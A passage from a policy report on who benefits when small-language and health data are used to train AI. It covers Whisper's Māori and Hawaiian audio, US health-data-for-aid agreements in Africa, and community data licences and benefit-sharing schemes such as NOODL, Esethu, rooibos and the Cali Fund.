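English speakers gain more in total, but each speaker of her language gains 30,000 times as much as each English speaker. Which group benefits more therefore depends on whether we count total gains or gains per person. The effect on English would be almost impossible to detect, because two training runs on the same data probably differ by more than one word in 100,000. In practice, the available evidence is cruder: whether the product supports the language, how many errors it makes, what it costs and who controls it.

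### Māori and Hawaiian speech in Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech and translates it into English, in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio found online with transcripts, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). This included 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, together about 0.25% of the total.

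Whisper was trained to translate Māori and Hawaiian speech into English rather than to transcribe it. *AudioPaLM* (2023), a paper on a rival speech model, lists all 1,381 hours of Whisper's Māori training audio as translation data. *Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of the Hawaiian audio came with English text, but that Whisper's training included no Hawaiian text. Translation into English is mostly useful to people who don't speak the original language, which is some evidence that outsiders were the main beneficiaries.

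The number of Māori hours may be too high. Radford and colleagues found that most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh in Whisper's translation data were English audio that their software had misidentified. That label had given Welsh more translation hours than French or Spanish. The same mistake could have happened with New Zealand English, since Māori has more translation hours in the list than Indonesian, which has far more speakers. If so, a scheme that paid per hour of audio might have paid Māori speakers for other people's recordings.

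Whisper transcribed Māori poorly. On a test that uses the same sentences in every language, its best version had a word error rate of 38.5% in Māori and 4.2% in English. This rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words for every hundred words spoken. If a service charged the same price per minute in both languages, Māori customers would have about nine times as many mistakes to correct.

Chaparala and colleagues measured an error rate of about 22% for Whisper on 57 short clips of Hawaiian speech. The model often missed the glottal stop, a consonant that English spelling doesn't mark, and confused long and short vowels. The researchers attribute these errors to the developers having optimised Whisper for English.

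OpenAI returned something valuable by letting anyone download the model for free. Chaparala and colleagues combined it with a small language model trained on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian and cut the error rate to about 20%, which would have been much harder starting from nothing. But everyone else could download the model too, including companies that Māori organisations had refused to work with. The only other thing contributors received was a sentence from OpenAI's researchers thanking the millions of people involved in creating the data.

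#### How Māori technologists responded

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster, was already building its own speech technology through its Papa Reo project. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, a post on the project's blog, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked why the press had paid so much attention to AI art and so little to Whisper. Willison (2023), a programmer, quotes their main questions in a blog post: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result.

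Their complaint was mostly about permission. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, agreed that such tools could help to revive Indigenous languages, but said, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told the Foundation that companies had no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data.

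In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell asked for consultation with Māori and a new version of OpenAI's Whisper trained without their language. A new version would not remove the copies people had already downloaded, so an open release makes it very hard to withdraw data later. Royalties would also be difficult, since nobody pays OpenAI to run a downloaded copy.

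Māori speakers would still have had a speech recogniser without Whisper. Te Hiku's model transcribes mixed English and Māori speech with 82% accuracy, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. NVIDIA supplied some of the technology. The test was different from OpenAI's, so the figures don't show which model is better. Papa Reo also wants to help other small language communities build their own tools. Jones says the benefits should go "directly to the people, not to outside corporations" (The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*).

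### Who gains from a small language's data?

Whisper's error rates closely follow the amount of transcription data in each language. Radford and colleagues estimate that errors halve for every sixteenfold increase in hours. The storyteller's language has 300 hours in the invented example, so halving its errors would take 4,800 hours in total, or about seven more minutes from each of its 40,000 speakers. English has about 438,000 hours, so halving its errors would take about seven million by the same rule. An extra hour of a small language therefore helps its own speakers far more than an extra hour of English helps English speakers.

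Very little data can be enough to start building a speech recogniser. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) describes training an older kind of recogniser on 40 minutes of short recordings from a spoken dictionary, which brought its error rate on careful speech below 50%. After the researchers added longer recordings, an adapted version of Whisper did best, with error rates of 14.66% on careful speech and 31.3% on conversation.

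Whisper applied to this small language what it had learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of audio in other languages. Speakers of small languages may therefore gain more accuracy from other people's data than other people gain from theirs. This is a fair objection to the idea that the benefits all flow one way, but it concerns only accuracy, and the income still goes to whoever sells the product.

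Data can also help speakers of a related language. Whisper doesn't support Akan, which is widely spoken in Ghana. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) adapted a small version of Whisper to Akan with about 100 hours of transcribed speech, reaching an error rate of 29.3%. It started from Whisper's Yoruba setting because Yoruba has the most similar sounds and alphabet. But the same small version had an error rate of 116% in Yoruba itself, which is possible because the model can add words nobody said. Its accuracy in Akan therefore probably came mostly from the Akan recordings and Whisper's general training, rather than from the Yoruba recordings.

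The effect on English depends on model size. Radford and colleagues compared models trained only to transcribe English with models trained on many languages and tasks. Among small models, the English-only ones did better. The largest multilingual models slightly outperformed their English-only counterparts, so other languages may have helped English a little. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the added languages from that of the added tasks, and it didn't measure the effect of Māori data on its own.

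On this evidence, a small language's data improves accuracy mainly for its own speakers, and perhaps a little for others. The council's description of data that mainly improves other people's systems applies much better to who owns the systems and earns the income than to who gets more accurate results. A community with this complaint has more reason to ask for control or a share of the income than for correction of a measured imbalance in quality.

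### Health data in return for aid

In early 2025 the US government dismantled its foreign aid agency, USAID, disrupting health services in many poor countries. It then began negotiating new health agreements with individual governments. You, Gao and Xu (2026), in *World Insights*, count more than 30 since December 2025, together worth $20 billion. They write for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look bad. But the Associated Press also reports that some African countries resisted demands for patient data (Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*).

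| Country | What the United States asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Health data and biological resources, with no guaranteed access to resulting treatments | Withdrew in February 2026 |
| Ghana | 25 years of health records, for five years of funding | Refused in April 2026 |
| Zambia | Patient data and specimens | Signed in October 2026 without these terms |
| Kenya | Aggregated health data | Signed in December 2025; a court annulled the deal a year later |

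These agreements fund treatment and disease tracking, not AI training, but they illustrate a risk that also applies to AI training. A government that hands over records may lose any say in what people build from them. Zimbabwe's spokesman complained that the United States offered no epidemiological data in return. Ghana's data protection chief said that ten American entities would have had access without Ghana's prior approval, and called this "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body".

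Kenya's written terms were better. According to researcher Shirley Genga's commentary *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (JURIST, 2026), the agreement covered only grouped, anonymous data and recognised Kenya's ownership of it. Kenyan law would prevail in any conflict, and the United States had to report breaches. But Kenya alone was responsible for keeping the data accurate and secure, and the agreement did not mention AI. Genga points out that an AI system can retain what it has extracted without needing the original dataset again, and may identify people in anonymous data. Owning the records would have given Kenya no claim on such a system.

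The Consumer Federation of Kenya, which took the government to court, wanted decisions based on the data to be public, auditable and jointly supervised (Creamer Media's *Kenyan court suspends health pact with US to hear data privacy case* (2025)). It also argued that Kenyan courts could not recall data or restrict its use once it had gone abroad (Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026)).

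The High Court suspended the agreement within days of its signing. The Court of Appeal later lifted the suspension because people who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might suffer irreparable harm (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)). On 8 December 2026 the High Court annulled both the health agreement and the data agreement. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), by the Kenyan health rights group KELIN, explains that the judge objected to the process behind them because it violated Article 10 of the constitution. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what Kenya's health data is worth or whether patients deserve a share of what others make from it.

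### Conversations from India

A great many people in India use American chatbots, but no Indian developer has a model that matches the leading ones. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes India as OpenAI's second-largest market. Outsiders can't tell how many Indian conversations companies train on, so India's case is much harder to assess than Whisper's.

Indian users at least benefit immediately, unlike the storyteller, who may never see the product. A question in Marathi probably helps the company improve its answers for other Marathi speakers. But Indians also write to chatbots in English, so a nurse in Hyderabad who corrects an answer about drug doses may improve the advice patients get in Leeds.

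A free or cheap service is poor compensation for these conversations, as it was for the novelist's work, if users who turn training off get the same service. The company may still be treating contributors fairly, since they had a choice, but only if they knew they could turn training off.

India has unusual bargaining power, and Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that it could use the size of its market to demand access to the most capable models and the means to develop its own. This would be good for India, but its leverage comes from its many customers rather than from the large amount of data it has supplied. The storyteller's community couldn't make the same demand, however rare its recordings are.

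### Is it colonialism?

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two scholars of media and communication, set out the theory of data colonialism in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Colonial powers treated land, minerals and labour as if they were free for the taking, and grew rich from them.
2. Companies now treat people's lives, recorded as data, in much the same way.
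3. The resulting wealth and power go to those who control the data, on terms that most people had no part in setting.

Couldry and Mejias compare data collection to colonialism in terms of who takes what and who profits, without claiming that it is as violent as conquest was. They apply the comparison to users everywhere, including those in rich countries. Māori critics mean something more specific, because outsiders took their land before taking their recordings. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, compares data to land and says that people who don't control their own data will "simply be re-colonised".

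The comparison with land is weakest on loss, since speakers still have their language after a recording is copied. Defenders of wide data collection can also argue that being left out is worse. Whisper had no training data for 20 of the 102 languages in one of its tests, and people who speak those languages can't benefit from a product that doesn't understand them. Residents get better service when a developer includes their language, as the Hawaiian researchers did.

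Restrictions may also keep a language out of products. Suppose a speech company expects $200,000 a year from sales in the storyteller's language. The company will probably pay if the community asks for a tenth of that, but if the community asks for $250,000, the company will leave the language out, and the speakers will get neither money nor a product. The risk is greatest for small languages, because sales in them are low and negotiating costs about as much as it does for a large language.

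These are good reasons for a community to share its data on reasonable terms, but they don't give a company the right to decide for the community. Local people used the railways that colonial governments built, but that didn't settle who should have chosen the routes. A community may also be able to build its own tools, as Te Hiku did. The replies are strongest for communities that have no realistic way to do so.

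The colonial comparison is most convincing when outsiders take over decisions, as Ghana feared. It therefore supports consent and control better than a royalty, since a colonial power that paid rent would still have made the decisions.

### Resources, access or money

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, discuss what richer countries and companies could do for others. Their report comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, a research organisation. They define international benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. This is a wider idea than returning something to the people behind the data, because a country can qualify without having contributed anything. The report describes three routes:

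| Route | What a country might receive | What the storyteller's community might get |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, skilled staff, knowledge of training methods | The means to build its own speech recogniser |
| Access | Applications, connections to a company's model, or open models | A recogniser that someone else designed |
| Money | Part of a developer's profits, shares in it, or payments from tax revenue | Cash for whatever it needs most |

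Giving people access is the quickest way to share a model's benefits, and OpenAI did this by releasing Whisper. But access helps little if the model works badly in the local language, and a company can end access to a model that runs on its own servers. Providing resources takes longer but leaves the community less dependent, as long as it can keep paying for chips and staff. Money is the most flexible, though a government may collect it and spend none on the people whose data was used.

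Dennis and colleagues find three common motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the interests of powerful states. The motive probably influences which route a government chooses. A government that wants to counter a rival's influence will prefer to spread its own companies' products, while one that cares about self-determination has more reason to share chips and training.

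The report also identifies five problems. Benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, or unworkable because the parties want different things. It may spread dangerous capabilities. Powerful states may refuse to share what gives them an advantage, or may use sharing to pressure weaker states.

Wiaterek and Snoeij think this last danger is close to the norm. They expect benefit sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China, and argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency. They add that talk of "benefits" appears to deny the "extractive roots" of the profits. They compare this with global health, where countries that supply genetic material have usually not received the resulting products in return, despite international agreements.

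GovAI's own list includes coercion, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely coercion is. The critics' argument is convincing when the benefit is access that a foreign company or government can cut off, but much weaker when it is money without conditions, which a country could spend on building its own models. Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to coordinate their demands, but they mainly pose questions for further research and don't propose a mechanism.

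The health agreements show how such pressure can work. A human rights assessment published by allAfrica (2026) raised concern that the United States was using health aid to obtain sensitive data and better terms on natural resources. Zambia shelved its agreement in May after the United States insisted on signing it with a minerals deal, according to You and colleagues.

### Owed for data or owed because of poverty?

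Many people who supplied data are also poor, so it is easy to confuse a claim based on their data with a claim based on their poverty. A claim based on data would still hold if the region became rich. Māori objections to Whisper pass this test, since New Zealand is already a rich country. Akan speakers have little basis for asking OpenAI to pay for their recordings, because Whisper didn't support their language, but those who are poor still have a strong claim to help.

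The claims also differ in who should pay and how much. Whoever used the data owes the people it came from, and the amount depends on what they contributed or what terms they would have accepted. Anyone who can afford it, including companies that have never trained a model, has a duty to help poor people, and the amount depends on need.

Data payments would be a poor substitute for aid. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. Giving each of them a dollar a day would cost about $256 billion a year, almost eight times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its early 2026 rate. The storyteller's community would get between $300 and $20,000 a year under the two rules for sharing speech revenue, enough to cover only a small part of the cost of a clinic.

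Confusing the claims can also make a bad bargain look generous. The United States promised Kenya about $1.6 billion over five years, or roughly $6 a year for each Kenyan. That seems an excellent price for data compared with the 16 cents a contributor might get from Anthropic's half-year revenue. But American aid had supported health care in Africa before these agreements. If Kenyans had a claim to that help because they needed it, the United States can't also count it as payment for their records. And if a government must choose between handing over data and losing HIV treatment, its consent is little evidence that the price was fair.

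Zambia managed to separate health funding from data sharing. The agreement it signed in October 2026 provides $1.52 billion from the United States and $975 million from Zambia over five years, without the clauses on patient data and specimens (Zimba, 2026, in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). Zambia can still offer its data later, in a negotiation where its patients' treatment is not at stake.

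## What terms have communities set, and what came back?

Zambia could refuse to hand over patient data because its government controlled the records. A community that wants similar power over its recordings can write a community licence and attach it to them before any company asks to use them. These licences are recent and have brought in very little money so far. Agreements over plants and genes are older, so their results are a better guide to what a community can expect.

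### How a community licence works

A licence permits what would otherwise be unlawful, so a community can license its data only if it has a legal right over it. Okorie and Omino (2025) say in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that this right can come from copyright, contracts, confidentiality or technical barriers such as a password.

The woman who recorded her stories gave them to a university archive, so her community may have none of these. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes the same problem. The organisation began designing licences for Indigenous communities in 2008, but found that their immediate concern was heritage material whose copyright they didn't hold. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that it now maintains digital labels that state a community's conditions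 but have no legal force. The Passamaquoddy people of north-eastern North America have put such labels on wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, bluntly advises Indigenous language projects not to store data at universities, or at least to make sure the community holds "the keys" to the database.

Suppose the storyteller's community had kept the recordings and licensed them itself. How well it could enforce the licence would depend on how a company got the data. If the company had signed an agreement, the community could sue for breach of contract and refuse further access.

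A company that scrapes the recordings has signed no contract, so the community would have to rely on copyright or a similar right. In the United States, the company could argue that training is fair use, as Judge Alsup found in *Bartz* for books that Anthropic had bought. In the EU, the licence could serve as an opt-out from text and data mining if crawlers could read it. The community would also have to detect the copying. It could plant a few recordings of invented words and test whether a commercial model recognised them, much as Chan and colleagues proposed for a public data trust. But few communities of 40,000 people can afford to sue a foreign developer, even with good evidence.

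The licence would be hardest to enforce against a company that bought a finished model from someone else. A licence can require anyone who passes on the recordings to keep the same terms, but this company would have only the model's parameters, not the recordings. If a court followed the British ruling in the Getty case, those parameters might not count as an adaptation of the recordings.

The best protection is therefore to control access to the data, but these controls also slow down researchers and local start-ups that the community would like to help.

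### Three licences compared

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that criticised Whisper's use of Māori speech, wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence. A kaitiaki is roughly a guardian. In the broadcaster's pronunciation app, Rongo, recordings stay on a learner's phone unless she shares them. If she does, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings and her pronunciation scores. It may use them to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and the revival of the language.

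A separate version covers the software that lets other programs use Te Hiku's speech tools. Kukutai reports that anyone who wants access must sign a binding agreement that forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and using the tools to build collections of Māori text or speech. Without that last ban, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio with Te Hiku's tools and train a competing model on the transcripts. People remain the guardians of the recordings they submit under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*.

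The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets terms by the user's country instead of their purpose. Okorie and Omino developed it in 2024 with African dataset creators and other legal scholars. They argue that ordinary open licences give a Kenyan start-up and a technology giant the same terms, although only the giant has the computers and staff to turn the data into a product quickly. NOODL has stricter terms for users in rich countries, who must provide a benefit before they use the data.

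The Esethu framework also distinguishes between users, but according to whether they are African. Research use is free, and non-African companies pay a fee. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a dataset of isiXhosa, a South African language with about 8 million native speakers.

| | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | Whoever provides the dataset | The organisations that created the dataset |
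| Who pays nothing | No set fee for anyone, but users must sign and have an acceptable purpose | Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Researchers everywhere, and African companies |
| What others owe | Benefits to the source community, with no fixed form | Whatever the provider asks for, such as money, computing power or joint work | A fee |
| Where the benefit goes | Māori capability and the language | To the provider, on behalf of the community | Entirely into new language data |
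| Main limits on use | No surveillance, tracking or building of Māori datasets | Credit the source and share adapted data on the same terms | No commercial use without a separate agreement |

NOODL sets stricter terms for users in high-income countries, a test that is easy to apply but does not match the problem it is meant to solve. Tarkowski (2026) points out in *An experiment in equitable data licensing* that China is not a high-income country, so its largest AI companies do not have to offer any benefit. A volunteer group in Lisbon would have to offer one. According to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped to develop the licence, users in a country that becomes high-income would have five years to comply with the stricter terms.

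It is also unclear whether local companies may sell what they make. Okorie and Omino, who helped design the licence, write that users from Africa and other developing countries may sell products based on the data only outside those countries. This would protect Dholuo speakers in Kenya from having to pay for products built on their own language, but a Kenyan start-up with a Dholuo dictation app would lose its most obvious customers. Tarkowski, an outside reader, finds no general limit on commercial use in the legal text. This disagreement makes it risky for a start-up to build a business on the licence.

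Esethu's rule for companies is simpler, but it depends on which companies count as African. A company qualifies if it is registered and based in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere and its largest shareholding is African. A foreign developer might be able to avoid the fee by setting up a subsidiary in Johannesburg. A company could also download the recordings from Hugging Face, claiming they are for research, and then use them in a product without disclosing it.

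#### How they measure up to the CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles in 2019. The name stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should gain from its data and decide how others use it. People who work with the data should be accountable to the community and help it develop its own skills. They should also judge harms and benefits, including those from possible future uses, by the community's values.

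Te Hiku's licence is strongest on authority to control, because the guardian can refuse any purpose it dislikes. Collective benefit is harder to assess because the licence doesn't specify an amount. Esethu has the clearest rule on benefit. Its commercial agreement requires all proceeds to go into producing more isiXhosa data, or data in another African language if the two contracting parties agree. The published extracts don't give isiXhosa speakers a vote on that choice.

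Under NOODL, the provider chooses the benefit, and the licence doesn't require it to consult the community first. Tarkowski suggests that consultation could become a norm, because the licence can't enforce it. The CARE principles don't set a rate or specify who may speak for a community, so a scheme can satisfy all four on paper without having paid anyone.

### What the licences have brought in

As of April 2026, NOODL had been used for only one dataset, according to Tarkowski. That dataset, DhoNam, is a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. A team at Maseno University held workshops where people who had helped create the data discussed how to share it and chose the licence themselves. This is good evidence that speakers can take part in the decision, but it doesn't show what users will pay.

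When Rajab and colleagues released the isiXhosa dataset, it contained only ten hours of reading by eight paid speakers. Adapting an existing speech model to the recordings reduced its error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. The improvement is useful, but nearly a third of the words would still be wrong or missing.

Rajab and colleagues also projected how fast licence fees could expand the dataset. Assuming monthly fees equal to 1% of the original production cost, growing by 20% a quarter, they concluded that it could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year. Those fees seem far too low for that. At the original cost per hour, the first month's fees would pay for six minutes of speech and the whole year's for about an hour and a half. The projection is not a record of money received, and reaching 893 hours would require far cheaper recordings or much higher fees.

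Te Hiku has returned more to its community than either of the African projects has to theirs, mainly as software: a pronunciation app, speech recognition and a platform for tribal radio stations. The IBR reports that New Zealand's business ministry funds the seven-year Papa Reo project, so licence fees didn't pay for all this. The licence may still have helped by keeping companies from using the data freely while Te Hiku built its own tools.

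### Wages, royalties and prices

Karya, an Indian non-profit that grew out of a Microsoft research project, pays people to record speech and do other data work on their phones. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage. By then it had paid about $800,000 to 30,000 people in rural India, an average of $27 each, or a little over five hours' work at $5 an hour. Karya capped each person's earnings at about $1,500 so that more people could take part.

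Besides these wages, Karya promises workers royalties when it sells their data again. At Karya's minimum rate, the storyteller's twelve hours would have earned her $60 in wages. If a second company later paid $10,000 for the 300 hours in her language, and Karya passed on the whole amount by the hour, she would receive another $400, much more than she earned for the original job. But the first buyer may insist on exclusive rights, or a second may find similar recordings for free, and then she would receive no royalty. A good hourly wage is much safer for someone who needs the money this month.

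The Mozilla Data Collective, where the DhoNam dataset is listed, lets dataset holders set their own terms and charge for access. The Mozilla Foundation's older project, Common Voice, asked volunteers to donate recordings that anyone could use for free. Tarkowski describes the newer platform as an attempt to share data responsibly while its holders keep control and ownership.

A community that can set its own price may still not find a buyer. A small community may also not know how much to ask, since reasonable methods of valuing the storyteller's recordings give anything from almost nothing to thousands of dollars. A platform could help by publishing past sale prices.

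### What happened with plants and genes

Drug, cosmetics and seed companies have long used plants that local people discovered or looked after. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that came into force in 2014, sets out how they should share the benefits:

1. A company asks the country where the plant or microbe comes from for permission to collect it. If it wants to use a community's knowledge, it needs the community's consent too.
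2. The two sides agree on terms, which can include fees, royalties, training or joint research.
3. The country issues a permit, which serves as proof of consent.
4. Authorities where the company works check that it obtained the material legally.

The protocol has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The United States, home to many of the largest biotechnology and AI companies, has not joined it. The protocol was also written for physical samples, so once a scientist has put a plant's genetic sequence in a public database, a company can use the sequence without visiting the country or asking anyone there. Training data has the same problem, because a community loses most of its bargaining power once a copy is online.

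#### Rooibos

South Africa's agreement on rooibos, a shrub used for herbal tea, is one of the few cases in which an entire industry pays. Khoi and San people used the plant long before anyone farmed it commercially. Their representatives and the rooibos industry signed the agreement in 2019, after nine years of negotiation. Processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the price they pay farmers for the crop. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

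The industry had at first disputed that rooibos depended on traditional knowledge at all. But it had a strong reason to settle, because South African law requires an agreement with the people who hold the knowledge for certain commercial uses of native plants. No such law protects the storyteller's community.

The levy is also simple, since nobody has to work out which family discovered which use of the plant. But it is charged at the stage where rooibos is cheapest. Suppose a processor buys a kilogram for 50 rand and a shop abroad sells it in teabags for 600. The 1.5% levy is 0.75 rand, or 0.125% of the shop price. A data royalty can have the same fault. If a company paid $10,000 for the storyteller's archive and earned $200,000 a year from the product, 1.5% of the data's price would be $150 once, while 1.5% of sales would be $3,000 a year.

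The main dispute over distribution is about who represents the beneficiaries. Separate San and Khoi trusts share the money. Many San now live far from the mountains where rooibos grows, while small farmers of Khoi descent still live among the plants. Some of these farmers have questioned whether national councils can represent them. Paying every member equally would also be hard, because the apartheid government classed most Khoi descendants as "Coloured" and left no reliable register of who belongs.

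#### The Cali Fund

Governments created the Cali Fund at a 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Colombia to collect payments for the use of genetic sequences in public databases. They asked large companies that profit directly or indirectly from the sequences to pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. The sectors covered include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services that use sequence data. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

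The fund's designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British companies TierraViva AI and Prozomix had paid $1,000 and $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085. Two others had promised a further $3,571. Indigenous peoples and local communities worldwide would share half of the money received, about $3,500.

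The most obvious explanation is that the payments are voluntary. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI notes that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. No country had a law encouraging payments. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether governments will accept its certificates as proof of payment so that companies don't pay twice. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that an international drug industry group had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The group says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies discover medicines.

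The choice between profit and revenue matters particularly for AI companies. A company with revenue of $100 million and a profit of $5 million would pay $50,000 under the profit rule and $100,000 under the revenue rule. A loss-making developer would owe nothing under the profit rule. The meaning of "indirect" use matters too. A company that trains a model on DNA sequences clearly uses them, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot developer does by training on biology papers.

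Governments discussed the fund again in Armenia in October 2026. A draft decision from the conference's president, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and invited views on what counts as direct and indirect use. It would allow early payouts only after the fund reached $150 million, divided as follows:

| Recipient | Rule in the draft | Amount |
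|---|---|---|
| Governments of developing countries | Equal shares | $15 million |
| Governments of developing countries | More for countries with lower incomes | $7.5 million |
| Governments of developing countries | More for countries with valuable biodiversity | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries | 90% of the communities' half | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | 10% of the communities' half | $7.5 million |

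The world has roughly 476 million Indigenous people, so the communities' half would be about 16 cents each, or less if other local communities were included. The money would have to fund shared projects to be of much use. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts by the end of the conference, but the fund was still nearly empty. At its pace up to October, it would take about 35,000 years to reach $150 million.

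The comparison with rooibos suggests that legal pressure matters more than a generous rate. A 1.5% levy on cheap raw tea has brought in around a hundred times as much as a request for voluntary contributions from some of the world's richest industries.

#### Basecamp Research

Basecamp Research, a London company, trains foundation models on genetic data that its partners collect in places such as caves, hot springs and rainforests. It negotiates permission before taking samples and promises royalties to the places the samples come from if the data leads to commercial products. It also records where each sample was found, so it knows where royalties are owed. This is difficult for models trained on the web, because their contributors are unknown.

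Knowing where a sample came from still doesn't tell us how much it contributed. Suppose the company agrees to pay 1% of a product's $10 million in sales. If the product is an enzyme copied from a microbe in one lake, the people responsible for the lake could receive the whole $100,000. If a model designed the enzyme by combining patterns from 10,000 sites, an equal split would give each site $10. Designs that draw on many sites will probably become more common as models get better at inventing new molecules.

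A signed royalty agreement is also only a promise of money, since a new drug can take more than ten years to reach the market and most candidates fail. A community that needs money sooner would do better to ask for a fee when the company takes the samples, along with a smaller royalty. To judge whether the arrangement works, outsiders would need to know how much each place has received and from which product, since the number of agreements doesn't show this.

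### Who may receive money for a community?

All these schemes need someone to sign the agreement and receive the money. Mahelona tells Indigenous project leaders to ask whether they are in a position to decide for everyone in their group. Most people could honestly answer yes for their own recordings, and perhaps for a local archive, but very few could for a whole language.

#### Members who live elsewhere

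Moving away doesn't undo someone's contribution to a dataset, so there is no good reason to exclude emigrants from payments for their own recordings. The licences treat emigrants inconsistently. CIPIT describes NOODL's ordinary recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, which seems to leave out a Dholuo speaker in London who wants to build a dictionary for her children. Esethu's shareholding test is meant to include Africans wherever they live, but it helps only those who own companies. Esethu's eight speakers all had to be based in South Africa, although people also speak isiXhosa in Zimbabwe and Lesotho.

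If money for the community as a whole pays for speech software in schools, it is reasonable to spend it where most of the children live, and emigrants can still use the software. But where people live is a poor way to decide who gets cash. A fair rule would pay contributors wherever they are and spend the shared money where the language is most used.

#### Groups that overlap

Several communities can contribute to a single dataset. For African language data, the Carnegie Endowment lists holders of traditional knowledge, developers and linguists who collect and label data, and people who post in the languages online. The storyteller's recordings might include a song from a neighbouring people, and the archive's linguist may have spent months transcribing them.

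NOODL comes with a "split sheet" on which everyone who works on a dataset records their role and agrees on a percentage share at the start. This works well for a known team but leaves out the neighbouring people, who didn't work on the dataset. Local Contexts has a label for material in which several communities have rights. It shows a buyer that they should ask more than one group, but it doesn't specify how to divide the money.

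A practical answer is to pay the known contributors first and hold back part of the money for groups that come forward later. For example, if a company paid $20,000 a year for the storyteller's language, the community could reserve $2,000 for such claims and spend whatever was left after three years. This is crude, but waiting for every possible claimant to agree could mean nobody gets paid.

#### Capture by leaders or the state

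Whoever receives the money can keep it or use it to reward supporters. The Cali Fund's draft rules allow payment through national governments, directly through institutions that Indigenous peoples choose, or through both. Paying through a government is simple for the fund but risky for a community in conflict with that government, perhaps over the land its plants come from. Direct payment avoids that risk, but the chosen institution may be no more accountable to ordinary community members than the state is.

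Esethu limits the problem by restricting how fees can be spent. If the contract requires all the money to go to recordings, leaders can't legally spend it on cars. But speakers can't choose to spend it on a clinic either, and the organisations that produce the recordings get steady work, which gives them an interest in deciding that the community needs more data.

Te Hiku has a stronger claim to act for others than most companies do. Tribes in New Zealand's far north set it up more than 30 years ago, and it works in the Māori language. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* reports that a government lab has adopted Te Hiku's licence, with permission, as the default for Māori cultural content. But many Māori belong to other tribes and didn't choose Te Hiku to act for them. It has convincing authority to refuse to sell recordings that people entrusted to it, but would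 have much less if it tried to sell Māori speech in general and keep the proceeds.

Refusing a sale requires less authority than making one, because a community can usually sell later if its guardian wrongly refuses, but after a wrongful sale the buyer already has copies of the data. A body that wants to sell should at least publish the price and its accounts, hold a vote and let members remove its leaders. Following these rules costs money, which is a problem when the whole payment is a few hundred dollars. A small community might reasonably join a larger association, as long as it can still refuse individual deals.

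#### People who refuse to sell

Some community members will think that selling a story is wrong at any price, for the same reasons that make payment for brain data controversial. Even if most speakers vote to license an archive, a storyteller whose funeral lament is in it can still object that the others had no right to sell it.

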